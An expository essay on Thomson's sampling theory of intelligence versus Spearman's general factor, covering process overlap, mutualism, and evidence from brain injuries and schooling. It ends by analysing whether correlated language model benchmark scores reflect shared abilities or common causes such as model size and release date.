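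Suppose a verbal item uses one executive process and one verbal process, each with a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0. Someone with an executive ability of −2 and a verbal ability of 3 has a 0.11 chance of answering correctly (0.119 × 0.953). If both processes belonged to the same domain, the abilities would add up to 1 and the chance would be 0.73. With separate domains, even unlimited verbal ability could not raise the chance above 0.119 while executive ability stayed at −2. Raising executive ability to 0 and leaving verbal ability at 3 would lift it to 0.48. Low executive ability would also limit this person's chance on a spatial item that needed the executive process, however good their spatial ability. Conway and colleagues call executive processes a bottleneck in this sense.

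The value of improving one process therefore depends on the other:

| | Verbal ability −2 | Verbal ability +2 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive ability −2 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Executive ability +2 | 0.10 | 0.78 |

Better verbal ability raises the chance of success by 0.67 when executive ability is high, but by only 0.09 when it is low. With purely additive scoring, improving one bond would raise everyone's score by the same amount. If scoring were strictly conjunctive, the improvement would raise a person's score only if all the other necessary bonds were present. Process overlap theory falls between the two because it is additive within domains and close to conjunctive across them.

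But a bottleneck doesn't always make tests correlate more strongly. Suppose that executive, verbal and spatial ability are independent, and that each is −2 in half the population and +2 in the other half. If a verbal and a spatial test each have 100 items like the one above, and all the items use the same executive process, the two scores correlate at about 0.38. If strength in one domain could make up for weakness in the other, they would correlate at about 0.49.

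Researchers disagree about which processes can compensate for one another. *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* (Frischkorn and von Bastian, 2021) says that executive processes cannot do so either. Someone who is good at ignoring distractions (+2) but bad at switching tasks (−2) would then have a 0.10 chance of meeting an item's executive demands, instead of the 0.50 chance they would have if one process could compensate for the other. The formula allows this compensation if all executive processes count as one domain, as they do in a simulation by Conway and colleagues.

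### What the structured pool can explain

The simulation had 1,000 imaginary people, each with 200 independent processes: 50 executive, 50 verbal, 50 spatial and 50 for fluid reasoning. Each of the three broad abilities (verbal, spatial and fluid reasoning) had three tests of 100 items. A verbal or spatial item drew on each executive process with a probability of 0.12 and on each process of its own domain with a probability of 0.28. For fluid reasoning items, these probabilities were swapped. Each item used 20 processes on average.

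With these probabilities, two verbal items share about 3.9 verbal processes and 0.7 executive ones. A verbal item and a spatial item share only the 0.7 executive processes, while a verbal item and a fluid reasoning item share 1.7. Across 200 runs, a standard model with three broad abilities beneath a general factor fitted the scores well, and fluid reasoning had the highest loading on the general factor, as it often does in people.

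Executive processes were drawn separately for each item, and none entered every item. The chance that a test of 100 items missed a particular executive process was 0.88¹⁰⁰, or about three in a million, so in practice every test used all 50. A person's average over these processes therefore influenced all nine scores, much as a general ability would, although no single process is a general ability.

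The structure also helps explain the effects of brain damage. Losing verbal processes would lower scores on verbal tests but not spatial ones, while losing executive processes would lower scores on both.

There is much weaker evidence that the widely shared processes are executive ones. The theory predicts that several independent executive processes each account for part of the general factor. When Conway and colleagues reanalysed three earlier data sets, with 243, 234 and 945 people, only one measure of executive function accounted for part of the general factor. They attributed this largely to the methods of the earlier studies, whose tasks do not isolate single processes.

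Frischkorn and von Bastian tried to isolate the processes statistically. They reanalysed data from 237 young adults who had taken four reasoning tests and twelve timed tasks. The timed tasks measured executive processes, which were ignoring distractions, switching between tasks and clearing outdated information from memory. General speed on these tasks correlated with reasoning at between −0.17 and −0.36 (negative because people with shorter response times tended to reason better). The parts specific to executive processes correlated with reasoning at between 0.02 and −0.22, and the relationship was inconsistent. In these data, speed explained more of the differences in reasoning than the executive processes did.

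### Overlap between brain regions

In 2011, Cristina Rabaglia, Gary Marcus and Sean Lane used a meta-analysis (a pooling of earlier studies) and computer simulations to argue that the positive manifold comes largely from different tasks relying on the same brain regions. They wanted to show that a mind with specialised parts could still produce positive correlations across all tasks. In the notebook *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model*, Shalizi treats their model as a version of Thomson's in which knowledge of brain anatomy helped to set some of the values.

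In principle, this approach lets researchers count the overlap before looking at any test scores. If one task used 40 equally important regions and another used 50, with 30 in common, Thomson's dice formula would predict a correlation of 30 / √(40 × 50), or 0.67. But a brain region is far larger than anything Thomson would have called a bond, and two tasks can activate the same region while using different circuits within it. Shalizi recommends the 2009 paper by Bartholomew and colleagues but calls its authors "shockingly naive" about interpreting brain scans.

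### Abilities that help one another grow

The rival theory that van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006 is called mutualism, and it needs no overlap between tests. They compared the mind to a lake, where one species can thrive because others do. Vocabulary helps reasoning to develop, for example, and reasoning helps vocabulary. Each ability xᵢ grows at a rate of

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

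The first term is growth at speed aᵢ towards the ability's own limit, Kᵢ, and the second adds the help from every other ability, where Mᵢⱼ is how strongly ability j helps ability i. With two abilities that help each other at strength M, growth stops when x₁ = K₁ + Mx₂ and x₂ = K₂ + Mx₁. If the limits are uncorrelated and equally variable, the final abilities correlate at 2M / (1 + M²), or 0.38 when M is 0.2. In a sampling model, tests that each measured a different bond would not correlate, but here the abilities themselves do. With M at 0.2, raising one ability's limit by one point would also raise the other ability's final level by about 0.2 points, although the two have no parts in common.

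Savi, Marsman and colleagues (2019), in *The Wiring of Intelligence*, instead explain the correlations between test scores by treating a person's knowledge as a network of facts and procedures. Each is either mastered or not, and two can be linked only if they are in the same state. Savi, Marsman and van der Maas (2021), in *Evolving networks of human intelligence*, give the example of a child learning addition. Sums the child solves by the same correct procedure become linked, a sum learned by heart stays separate, and a systematic mistake can link sums the child gets wrong. Scores correlate because linked items tend to be mastered or missed together. But the mathematics guarantees positive correlations only for a fixed network, and Savi and colleagues have not yet found a fully satisfactory way to let the network grow.

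### How the versions differ

| Version | What test performance depends on | Is the sampling random? | How contributions combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson's bonds | Many small, unspecified causes | Yes, from one pool | They add up |
| Bonds model of 2009 and 2013 | The same, but people may have different numbers of them | Yes, from one pool | They add up |
| Continuous weights | Eight independent abilities | All tests use all eight, with random weights | They add up, though some lower the score |
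| Process overlap theory | Executive and domain-specific processes | Only within each kind of process | They add up within a domain and multiply across domains |
| Overlapping brain regions | Regions of the brain | Not entirely, since anatomy guides some of the numbers | Much as in Thomson's model |
| Mutualism | Abilities that develop together | It needs no sampling | Abilities strengthen one another |
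| Wiring model | Facts and procedures | It needs no sampling by tests | Linked items share the same state |

Process overlap theory and the model based on brain regions are closer to Thomson's first dice experiment, with its prearranged overlaps, than to his mature view of the mind as comparatively undifferentiated. Mutualism and the wiring model differ more fundamentally from Thomson's model because they explain how the underlying abilities come to be related. Sampling can still operate alongside them, since a test may draw on several abilities that have also helped one another grow. Savi and colleagues describe an extended version of mutualism that includes both sampling by tests and central resources such as working memory.

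## Can a sampling model be told apart from a general factor?

Correlations between test scores cannot show whether the scores reflect one general ability or many overlapping ones, because both theories predict the same correlations. Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary defend Thomson's bonds model, but they concede in *Measuring mental capacity* that it is "statistically indistinguishable" from Spearman's general factor model. They still think the two models give radically different accounts of how the brain works.

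Because a test's richness equals the square of its loading, any table of correlations that fits the sampling model fits the general factor model about equally well, and vice versa, if the pool is large. Testing more people makes the correlations more precise but doesn't help decide between the two models.

Other features of the scores are unlikely to distinguish the two theories. In the sampling model, each score is a sum of many small independent contributions, so it follows a bell curve. If g and the specific parts also follow bell curves, the averages, spreads and correlations determine the rest of the scores' distribution, and the two theories agree on all of these. Protzko and Colom (2021), in *Testing the structure of human cognitive ability*, conclude that statistical fit is not enough to choose between such theories, and that researchers should test the causal connections each theory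 predicts.

### The geometry of expected scores

In *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model*, Shalizi suggests another way to separate the theories using scores alone. He looks at expected scores, the scores people would get without noise. Suppose a single factor determines the expected scores on four tests, with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. Someone one standard deviation above average on g has expected scores equal to these loadings, and someone two standard deviations above has double. On a graph with one axis per test, everyone falls on a straight line. Two factors would spread people over a plane. But if there are more bonds than tests, people can fall anywhere, because two people with the same total may be strong in different bonds.

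Shalizi offers this only as an idea for future work and says he may be missing something. The difficulty is deciding what counts as noise. In Spearman's theory, the specific part of a score can be a lasting ability, which would not average out if the person retook the test many times. The expected score on test 1 is then λ₁g + s₁, and people no longer fall on a line because the specific parts vary independently.

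Suppose that test 4 has a loading of 0.5 on the general factor, and that people's scores correlate at 0.9 when they retake it. The general factor then accounts for 25% of the variance, lasting specific abilities for 65% and noise for 10%. Repeated testing could therefore refute a theory in which everything except the general factor is noise, but it could not distinguish Thomson's theory from Spearman's.

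### Are bonds just pieces of g?

Tredoux thinks the sampling model and the general factor model are indistinguishable because they are the same model. If a bond can contribute to any test, he argues, it is already a small piece of general ability, and the pool of bonds is g divided into parts. A test's richness plays the role of a loading, and the formula for the correlation between two tests is the usual product of loadings. Thomson warned psychologists against treating g as a real thing, but on this view his own model replaces one unobserved cause with hundreds.

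Thomson had heard a version of this objection by 1949. He answered that his theory claimed not only that g was composite but also that the causes behind the factors formed "an inextricable tangle". A more concrete answer is that the two theories make different predictions about change, even though they agree about correlations. In Thomson's theory, a bond can enter any test, but each test uses only some of the bonds. If a bond enters tests 1 and 3 but not tests 2 and 4, strengthening it will raise only the scores on tests 1 and 3, whereas raising g should raise all four.

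As long as nobody can count a test's bonds directly, Tredoux is right that richness does not explain why vocabulary, for example, should have a higher loading than telling tones apart.

Spearman allowed that g might have parts if they always contributed in the same ratio, like an income in pounds and francs when the exchange rate is the same everywhere. But he argued that the tetrad differences could not vanish if some tests depended more on ability and others more on zeal. This is correct for two parts, but Thomson showed that with hundreds of parts drawn at random, the tetrad differences will be close to zero even if the ratios differ from test to test.

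A related objection is that sampling would explain g without refuting it. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, an essay replying to Shalizi, compares g to height, which is a sum of many bone lengths and still a real dimension on which people differ. The comparison works well for description and prediction. But lengthening someone's thigh bone would make them taller without lengthening their other bones, so a real dimension need not cause its parts.

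The essay also cites a 2004 study by Wendy Johnson and colleagues, who found that the general factors from three different sets of tests were statistically indistinguishable. The essay argues that sampling should give each set its own general factor, since each set uses different abilities. But in Thomson's model, two tests correlate at the product of their loadings whether or not they belong to the same set. All three general factors would estimate a person's total over the pool, so this result is also compatible with both theories.

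### If the dice are fair, why do people differ?

Spearman complained, under the heading "A Conclusive Objection", that sampling leaves no room for differences between people. In reality, he wrote, the dice are "very heavily loaded in favour of some individuals".

Independent bonds make people's totals very similar, but small differences in ability can produce large differences in results. Suppose a problem takes 100 steps and one wrong step spoils the answer. Someone who gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of solving it, compared with 13% for someone who gets each step right 98% of the time. Test scores also have no natural unit, and a test can consist of items that magnify small differences. Spearman's objection therefore does not refute the theory, but its defenders still need to explain the large differences that people show outside tests. Giving some people more bonds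 than others would explain them, but it would also bring back a common cause.

### A vague theory and a simple task

According to Tredoux, the psychologist Arthur Jensen considered Thomson's theory too vague to be directly falsifiable. In a passage from his 1998 book, quoted in *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, Jensen argues that a defender of sampling can explain any correlation by saying that the tests share many elements if it is strong and few if it is weak. This criticism is fair for Thomson's version, which left bonds undefined, but less so for later versions such as process overlap theory, which specifies the widely shared processes in advance and can therefore be wrong about them.

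Tredoux reports that in 1987 Hans Eysenck found the sampling theory unlikely in light of reaction times and other data from very simple tasks. Jensen gave the example of choice reaction time, which is how quickly a person responds to one of several possible signals. It correlates more strongly with an untimed vocabulary test than with a test of clerical checking speed, even though it looks more like the clerical test.

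Thomson's formula shows how much of the pool a simple task would have to use. In the data that Frischkorn and von Bastian reanalysed, correlations between general speed on simple timed tasks and reasoning ranged from 0.17 to 0.36, ignoring the sign. If a reasoning test uses 64% of the pool, the timed tasks would together have to use about 5% to 20% of it. 5% is easy to believe, but 20% is surprising for tasks that involve so little thinking.

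A defender of the sampling model could reply that even pressing a button requires alertness, eyesight and an understanding of the instructions. Jensen explained g as the speed or efficiency of the brain as a whole. If he was right, all the bonds would work faster in some people than in others, so they would not be independent. Reaction times may therefore be a bigger problem for the independence of the bonds than for the claim that tests overlap.

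### The missing uncorrelated tests

Psychologists have struggled to build good mental tests that do not correlate, although this might seem easy if the mind contains many independent abilities and different tests can use different ones. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* collects several failed attempts to measure separate abilities. Louis Thurstone announced seven independent abilities in 1938, but Spearman and Eysenck showed that his tests correlated and that his data were compatible with a general factor. J. P. Guilford proposed as many as 160 abilities and reported in 1964 that up to a quarter of the correlations between varied tests did not differ from zero. His subjects were mostly university students, who differ less in ability than the general population, and this weakens correlations. A later reanalysis corrected for such problems and found all the correlations positive.

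The designers of the 1989 Woodcock-Johnson tests regarded g as a statistical artefact and wanted to measure nine broad abilities. All the correlations among their 29 tests were still positive, ranging from 0.046 to 0.728. In a study of twins and their families, participants took 42 tests from three separately designed sets, and all 861 correlations among them were positive.

Thomson's model predicts some of this, since narrowing two tests reduces their correlation without removing it. If each test used only 50 of 1,000 bonds, the two would still share two or three on average and correlate at about 0.05. A researcher would need around 3,000 people to have a good chance of distinguishing that correlation from zero. Van der Maas and colleagues add that tests of a single attribute, which should not correlate, appear impossible to develop.

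The missing tests are therefore good evidence against a mind divided into entirely separate parts, which Thomson did not believe in either, and weaker evidence against a common pool. They leave open the possibility that the same few hundred bonds enter every test worth giving. Those bonds would always act together, so for practical purposes they would be a general ability. In Thomson's model, by contrast, hardly any bonds enter every test in a large set, and different interventions should affect different groups of tests.

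### What damage should do to the scores

The four tests from before draw on a pool of 1,000 bonds. If an injury lowers a person's general ability by one standard deviation, the four scores should fall in proportion to their loadings, by 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 standard deviations.

An injury that destroyed random bonds throughout the pool would produce the same pattern. The number of bonds a test loses is proportional to its richness, p, but the standard deviation of its scores is proportional only to √p. The fall in its score, measured in standard deviations, is therefore proportional to √p, which is the test's loading. So damage can distinguish the theories only if it is selective.

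About 150 of the 1,000 bonds enter tests 1 and 2 but neither of the others (0.64 × 0.49 × 0.64 × 0.75 ≈ 0.15). An injury to these bonds would lower two scores and leave the other two unchanged. In Spearman's original theory no single cause could do this, because each cause affects either all the tests or just one. Later theories with broad abilities do allow it, but tests 1 and 2 should then correlate more strongly than expected from their loadings, which the sampling model does not require.

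The table shows how far each score falls, in standard deviations. In every row but the first, the overall size of the damage is arbitrary, so only the proportions within the row matter.

| What the injury weakens | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Random bonds throughout the pool | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Only the bonds that tests 1 and 2 alone use | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
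| The specific part of test 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| All the bonds that test 4 uses | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The last row follows from the rule that if an injury weakens all the bonds in test A equally, the loss on any other test B equals the loss on A multiplied by the correlation between A and B. Test 4 correlates with test 1 at 0.40, so a fall of 2.0 in test 4 means a fall of 0.8 in test 1. The sampling model therefore makes a testable prediction that a large loss in one ability should bring a noticeable loss in any ability that correlates strongly with it.

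### Evidence from brain injuries

In a passage quoted in *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, Jensen argued that this prediction fails in cases of brain damage, blindness, deafness and chromosomal anomalies. He compared two highly correlated abilities to two electric motors running off one battery. The motors share no parts, and a fault in one does not affect the other, but both slow as the battery runs down.

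The argument is strong against a model with additive scoring and evenly drawn bonds, where a severe loss in one test requires damage to many bonds. It is weaker if scoring is conjunctive, so that one missing bond is enough to fail a test. A blind person cannot do a visual puzzle, however well they reason, but the other bonds the puzzle uses may be intact and still available for a vocabulary test.

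Protzko and Colom compared several families of theories using the same kind of evidence. They concluded that focal lesions of the cortex (injuries confined to one area of the brain's outer layer) cause local deficits, not a decline in all abilities. They judged that this evidence best supports the bifactor model, where each test depends on g and separately on a broad ability, and the bond model, though they say only that one form of the bond model is possibly consistent with the evidence. They judged mutualism and models that sample mental processes to be inconsistent with it.

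Protzko and Colom thus kept a version of the sampling theory, which Jensen had rejected on similar grounds. The two conclusions are easier to reconcile if the bonds that similar tests draw on lie close together. Local deficits rule out theories in which any injury must affect every ability, but they don't rule out g, since an injury may miss whatever g depends on.

Some injuries do have wide effects. *Neuropsychological evidence of multi-domain network hubs in the human thalamus* (2021) compares 20 patients who had lesions in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, with 42 patients who had lesions of similar size elsewhere. Damage to one part of the thalamus was most likely to cause widespread deficits. That part may support a general ability, or many separate processes may depend on connections through it.

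Sozer, Griffis and colleagues (*Cognition disconnected*, 2026) studied 473 patients with focal brain damage, using up to 23 tests taken at least three months after the injury. A bifactor model fitted the scores better than one with only correlated broad abilities (0.948 against 0.912 on an index where 1 is a perfect fit). Low g was mainly associated with left-hemisphere damage. Two patients illustrate the difference between general and local losses. Both seemed to have poor visuospatial ability, but the one with a right-hemisphere lesion had average g, while the one with a left-hemisphere lesion had low g and intact visuospatial ability once the researchers separated it from g.

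These maps show where damage lowers many scores together, but the g in them is still a factor extracted from correlations. If many widely used bonds lay close together in the left hemisphere, the maps would look the same. Sozer and colleagues raise one such possibility, that almost all the tests draw on language to some extent. They doubt that an excess of verbal tests explains the result, because their set had roughly equal numbers of verbal and visual tests, but they leave the question open.

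A stricter test would check whether each patient's losses were proportional to the loadings. This would require scores from before the injury, but the study compared patients with norms for people of similar age and education. Language model researchers can avoid this problem by testing the same model before and after switching off parts they choose.

### Does schooling raise g?

Interventions can also raise scores. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, cite a Norwegian reform that extended compulsory schooling from seven years to nine at different times in different areas. Data on more than 100,000 men suggest that each extra year raised IQ by 3.7 points on average. However, one cannot tell from a single IQ score whether the gain was general.

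Ritchie and colleagues analyzed data on 1,091 people born in 1936. Most had taken an intelligence test in Scotland at about age 11, and the group took ten varied tests at about 70. The researchers compared three models of how schooling affected the later scores, all accounting for the childhood score. In model A, schooling affected the tests only through g. Model B added direct effects on two tests. In model C, schooling had no effect on g but directly affected seven of the ten tests.

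Model C fitted best. Its score on the Akaike information criterion, which measures fit with a penalty for complexity, was 19.1 points lower than model A's and 9.9 lower than model B's (lower is better). The largest effect was on remembering stories, where one standard deviation of extra schooling (about 1.1 years) was associated with a gain of 0.15 standard deviations. The gains on six other tests ranged from 0.06 to 0.12. The three tests without a reliable effect all involved holding a sequence of numbers, letters or positions in mind.

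The ranking stayed the same when the researchers changed some details of the models, although in one analysis model C was only 1.8 points better than model B. All three models fitted the data well in absolute terms. The study was observational, so nobody was assigned to more or less schooling. Almost 60 years passed between the two rounds of tests, and a general benefit could have faded by the second round. Because the participants took only one test as children, the researchers could not measure how g had changed.

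Even if the finding is correct, it is compatible with both theories. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* (2020) explains that if g is a cause, the finding suggests that education does not raise it. If g merely emerges from narrower abilities, it would not be surprising for education to affect only some of those abilities directly. Spearman himself had expected education to influence specific abilities much more than g.

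Evidence from practice is ambiguous in the same way. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* cites a 2007 meta-analysis in which people who retook tests gained most on those with the lowest g loadings, and takes this as a sign that g is hard to train. But the sampling model predicts a similar pattern if practice improves the same number of specific bonds in each test, because those bonds are a larger share of a test that uses fewer bonds. The gain in standard deviations would be 1.6 times as large on a test that uses 250 bonds as on one that uses 640.

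The sampling model predicts that some of the gain from schooling should spread to tests that share the improved bonds. In the Scottish data, scores for remembering stories correlated at 0.40 with scores for repeating mixed letters and numbers in order. If schooling improved all the bonds used in remembering stories equally, and this raised story scores by 0.15 standard deviations, then letter and number scores should have risen by about 0.06. That equals the smallest effect the researchers kept in model C, so the study could easily have missed it.

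## Does overlap explain why language model scores correlate?

Benchmark scores correlate more strongly across language models than test scores do across people. In Thomson's model, correlations this strong would mean that each benchmark draws on most of the pool of bonds. But his model also assumes that the bonds are independent, which is doubtful for language models because a larger training run tends to improve many abilities at once. Even a slight tendency like this can produce correlations this strong between benchmarks that share no abilities.

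### How strongly the scores correlate

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models, ranging from 0.4 billion to 530 billion weights, on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of benchmarks. The average correlation between pairs of tasks was 0.56, and tasks that called for the same kind of ability generally correlated most strongly. Three factors accounted for 82% of the variance, and the researchers interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). The three-factor model fitted the scores poorly, as expected with almost as many tasks as models, but a second method better suited to small samples found much the same factors.

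The correlations among the three factors ranged from 0.22 to 0.51. Burnell and colleagues note that human abilities correlate too. They cite process overlap theory, which explains this by proposing that complex tasks tend to need several abilities at once. Conway, who devised that theory with Kovacs, co-wrote the paper.

In a later, much larger study, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-copies until 591 remained. They used twelve tests of commonsense reasoning, mathematics, reading and factual knowledge. All the correlations were positive, ranging from 0.35 to 0.99 with an average of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. The average correlation between human tests is about 0.45 to 0.50. Part of the gap may come from better measurement,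 since some of the model tests had thousands of questions and models do not get tired. Among the six model tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation was 0.63.

A single factor was not enough to explain these scores. Four of the tests show why. HellaSwag asks for the likeliest continuation of a scene, and WinoGrande asks which of two words completes an ambiguous sentence. GSM8K consists of school word problems, and the fourth test combines algebra, statistics and econometrics. Numbering them in that order, the correlations that Ilić and Gignac report give these products:

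r₁₂r₃₄ = 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76

r₁₃r₂₄ = 0.58 × 0.73 = 0.42

r₁₄r₂₃ = 0.61 × 0.69 = 0.42

Two of the tetrad differences are therefore about 0.34, which is far too large to be due to chance in a sample of 591. A pool divided into a verbal and a mathematical cluster would produce this pattern, but a pool sampled evenly would not.

The recent studies find an even stronger general factor. The ten benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* include graduate-level science, competition mathematics, programming and command-line tasks. Loadings on the factor that accounted for 75% of the variance across the 156 models ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many disciplines, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond's science questions. A standard procedure for choosing the number of factors indicated one. However, it also indicated one for Ilić and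 Gignac's data, and a one-factor model then failed to fit those data.

Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the table was empty because developers rarely run old benchmarks on new models. Only 19 models had scores on all five core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first principal component, the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of their variance as possible, accounted for 90% of that variance. A factor analysis usually gives a slightly lower share, because the first principal component would account for at least 20% even if the five benchmarks were unrelated. A share of 90% corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.87.

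### Reading the correlations as richness

Thomson's formula turns these averages into estimates of richness. If every test has the same richness p, any two should correlate at √p × √p, which is p. An average correlation of 0.73 then means that each test uses 73% of the pool. The table gives the average for each analysis, including two that adjust for the size or release date of the models. The figures of 0.75 and 0.87 are calculated from the reported loadings and the first component's share.

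| Analysis | Models | Tests | Average correlation, or richness if all tests are equally rich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 0.56 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 0.75 |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 0.87 |
| Krakauer, adjusted for release date | 19 | 5 | 0.71 |
| Kearns (correlations between ranks) | 4,395 | 19 | 0.64 |
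| Kearns, adjusted for model size | 4,395 | 19 | 0.48 |

If tests differ in richness, each test's richness is its loading squared. For the 156 models, richness is 89% for GPQA Diamond and 70% for Terminal-Bench. With random draws, the two would share 62% of the pool (0.89 × 0.70), although one consists of science questions and the other of practical command-line tasks. All ten benchmarks would share about 5% of the pool.

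Correlations between test scores reflect only the abilities in which models differ. If all 156 models read English equally well, reading adds the same amount to every model's score and has no effect on the correlations. Capable models differ least in the most obvious shared abilities, such as reading English and following instructions. An overlap of 62% would therefore have to consist largely of less obvious abilities, which makes it harder to accept.

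The estimates of richness also depend on how hard a test is for the models. The lowest correlation in Ilić and Gignac's data, 0.35, is between two tests made from the same collection of elementary mathematics problems. Tests this similar should share many bonds. But the models averaged just 33% and 31% on them, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Many models were probably guessing on most questions, which hides whatever the tests have in common. The usual correction for measurement error raises the correlation only to about 0.44. A test can therefore correlate weakly with others because it is too hard for most of the models, even if it draws on a large part of the pool.

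The adjusted figures in the table raise a more serious problem for the overlap explanation. Removing the effect of release date lowers the average correlation between the five core benchmarks from 0.87 to 0.71. The benchmarks did not change, so their richness cannot have fallen, and the unadjusted correlations must reflect something besides overlap.

### What happens when all the bonds improve together

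Thomson's assumption that the bonds are independent is hard to believe for language models, because some have a thousand times as many weights as others and have learned from far more text. A larger training run would normally improve a model's knowledge of history, its arithmetic and its programming, even if the three had nothing in common.

The following calculation, which does not appear in any of these studies, extends Thomson's dice formula to bonds that are not independent. Suppose every bond has a variance of 1 and every pair of bonds correlates at *c* across models. One test uses *a* bonds, another uses *b*, and they share *s*.

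To get the covariance of the two scores, pair each bond in the first test with each bond in the second. This makes ab pairs. In s of them, a bond meets itself, which adds 1. Each of the other ab − s pairs adds c, so

covariance = s + c(ab − s)

The variance of the first score comes from pairing its bonds with one another. The a pairs of a bond with itself add 1 each, and the other a(a − 1) pairs add c each:

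variance = a + ca(a − 1)

The second test's variance has the same form, with b in place of a. The correlation is therefore

r = [s + c(ab − s)] / √{[a + ca(a − 1)] × [b + cb(b − 1)]}

When c is zero, this is Thomson's original formula.

Suppose c is 0.05 and two tests have 100 bonds each, with none in common. Their covariance is 0.05 × 10,000 = 500, and each variance is 100 + 0.05 × 9,900 = 595, so the tests correlate at 500/595, or 0.84. If the bonds were independent, the tests would need 84 bonds in common to correlate as strongly.

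Such a small c has this effect because each test has only 100 bonds but 9,900 pairs of different bonds. Each pair adds only slightly to the variance of the total score, but together the pairs add more than the individual bonds do. The next table shows the correlation between two tests of 100 bonds for several values of c.

| Bonds in common | c = 0 | c = 0.01 | c = 0.05 | c = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
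| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 80 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

At c = 0.05, going from no overlap to 50% overlap raises the correlation only from 0.84 to 0.92. A strong correlation is therefore weak evidence of how much two tests overlap, unless the bonds are known to be independent.

The average correlation of 0.73 that Ilić and Gignac found could come from tests that share 73 of their 100 bonds, if all bonds are independent. It could also come from tests that share no bonds, if the bonds correlate with each other at 0.026. To produce that correlation between bonds, the scale of training would need to explain only 2.6% of the variation in each one. Detecting so weak an influence on a single bond would require testing hundreds of models, but the same influence would explain most of the variation in a total of 100 bonds.

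The two cases differ greatly in practice. Suppose developers strengthen every bond that one test uses and no others. If the tests share 73 bonds, the score on the second test would rise 73% as much as the score on the first, but if they share none, the second score would not change.

### Adjusting for size and date

A model's size and release date predict its benchmark scores. In the data of Burnell and colleagues, the logarithm of a model's size correlated at 0.70 with comprehension, 0.51 with reasoning and 0.49 with language modelling. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the general factor and the number of weights. The gains were steepest up to about 10 billion weights, and size accounted for roughly a quarter of the factor's variance. Krakauer found that release date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance in scores on each of the five core benchmarks.

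If a common cause explains the correlations, they should shrink once researchers subtract its effect. Kearns tried this with 4,395 models and 19 groups of puzzles from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, such as detecting sarcasm, evaluating logical formulas and tracking objects as they change places. For each group, Kearns fitted a curve that predicts a model's score from its size, then correlated the prediction errors across groups. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few correlations became slightly negative. Krakauer made a similar adjustment, using a straight line for release date instead of a curve for size.

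In principle, this kind of adjustment can remove the problem completely. If a single common cause acts equally on all bonds and researchers can measure it exactly, subtracting its effect leaves independent bonds, and Thomson's formula applies again. The two tests with no bonds in common would then correlate at 0 instead of 0.84.

But the adjustment requires a very good measure of the common cause. The two tests still correlate at 0.50 after the adjustment if the measure correlates with the true cause at 0.9, and at 0.73 if it correlates at 0.7. The remaining correlations of 0.48 and 0.71 in the two studies could therefore occur with substantial overlap or with none.

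The number of weights is a rough measure of the scale of training because it ignores the amount and quality of the training text. Release date is also a rough measure, because developers often release large and small models in the same month. Kearns adjusted for size and Krakauer for date, but neither adjusted for both. Shared ancestry among models is another common cause of correlated scores, and neither adjustment removes it. Many models on public leaderboards are fine-tuned or merged versions of other models, and those derived from a strong model are likely to do well on everything.

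Adjusting for model size can also remove real overlap. If larger models do better mainly because they store more facts, and many tests require those facts, subtracting the effect of size will make the tests look less related than they are. So the remaining correlation is neither a minimum nor a maximum for the overlap.

Kearns compares factor analyses to argue that the general factor is a stand-in for model size. In an ordinary factor analysis of the 19 groups of puzzles, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance the groups shared. In an analysis that included size, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%, and Kearns concludes that the single dominant factor was an illusion.

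However, that second model also transformed the scores to correct for their flattening near chance and near 100%. Kearns fitted a third model with the transformed scores but without size, and its two largest factors accounted for 41% and 37%. The transformation therefore broke up the dominant factor, and including size made almost no difference. All of these models let their factors correlate, so the tests may still have something general in common even after one large factor has split into two. Size did account for 47% of the variance in the original dominant factor, but that leaves about half unexplained. Kearns acknowledges that the analysis cannot support causal claims.

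### Is the general factor getting weaker?

Krakauer divided the models into periods to see whether the general factor changed over time. Among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance in the five core benchmarks. Among those released between April and September 2024, it accounted for 77%. Krakauer attributes the fall to specialisation. In the first period, developers all took the same approach, training larger models on more text. In the second, they began to try different designs and to train models for specific uses such as programming.

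Such a fall would make sense if the correlations came mainly from a common cause. As long as scale is the main difference between models, all of their abilities vary together. When developers start to improve particular abilities, the bonds become less correlated, and so do benchmark scores, even though the benchmarks still use the same bonds.

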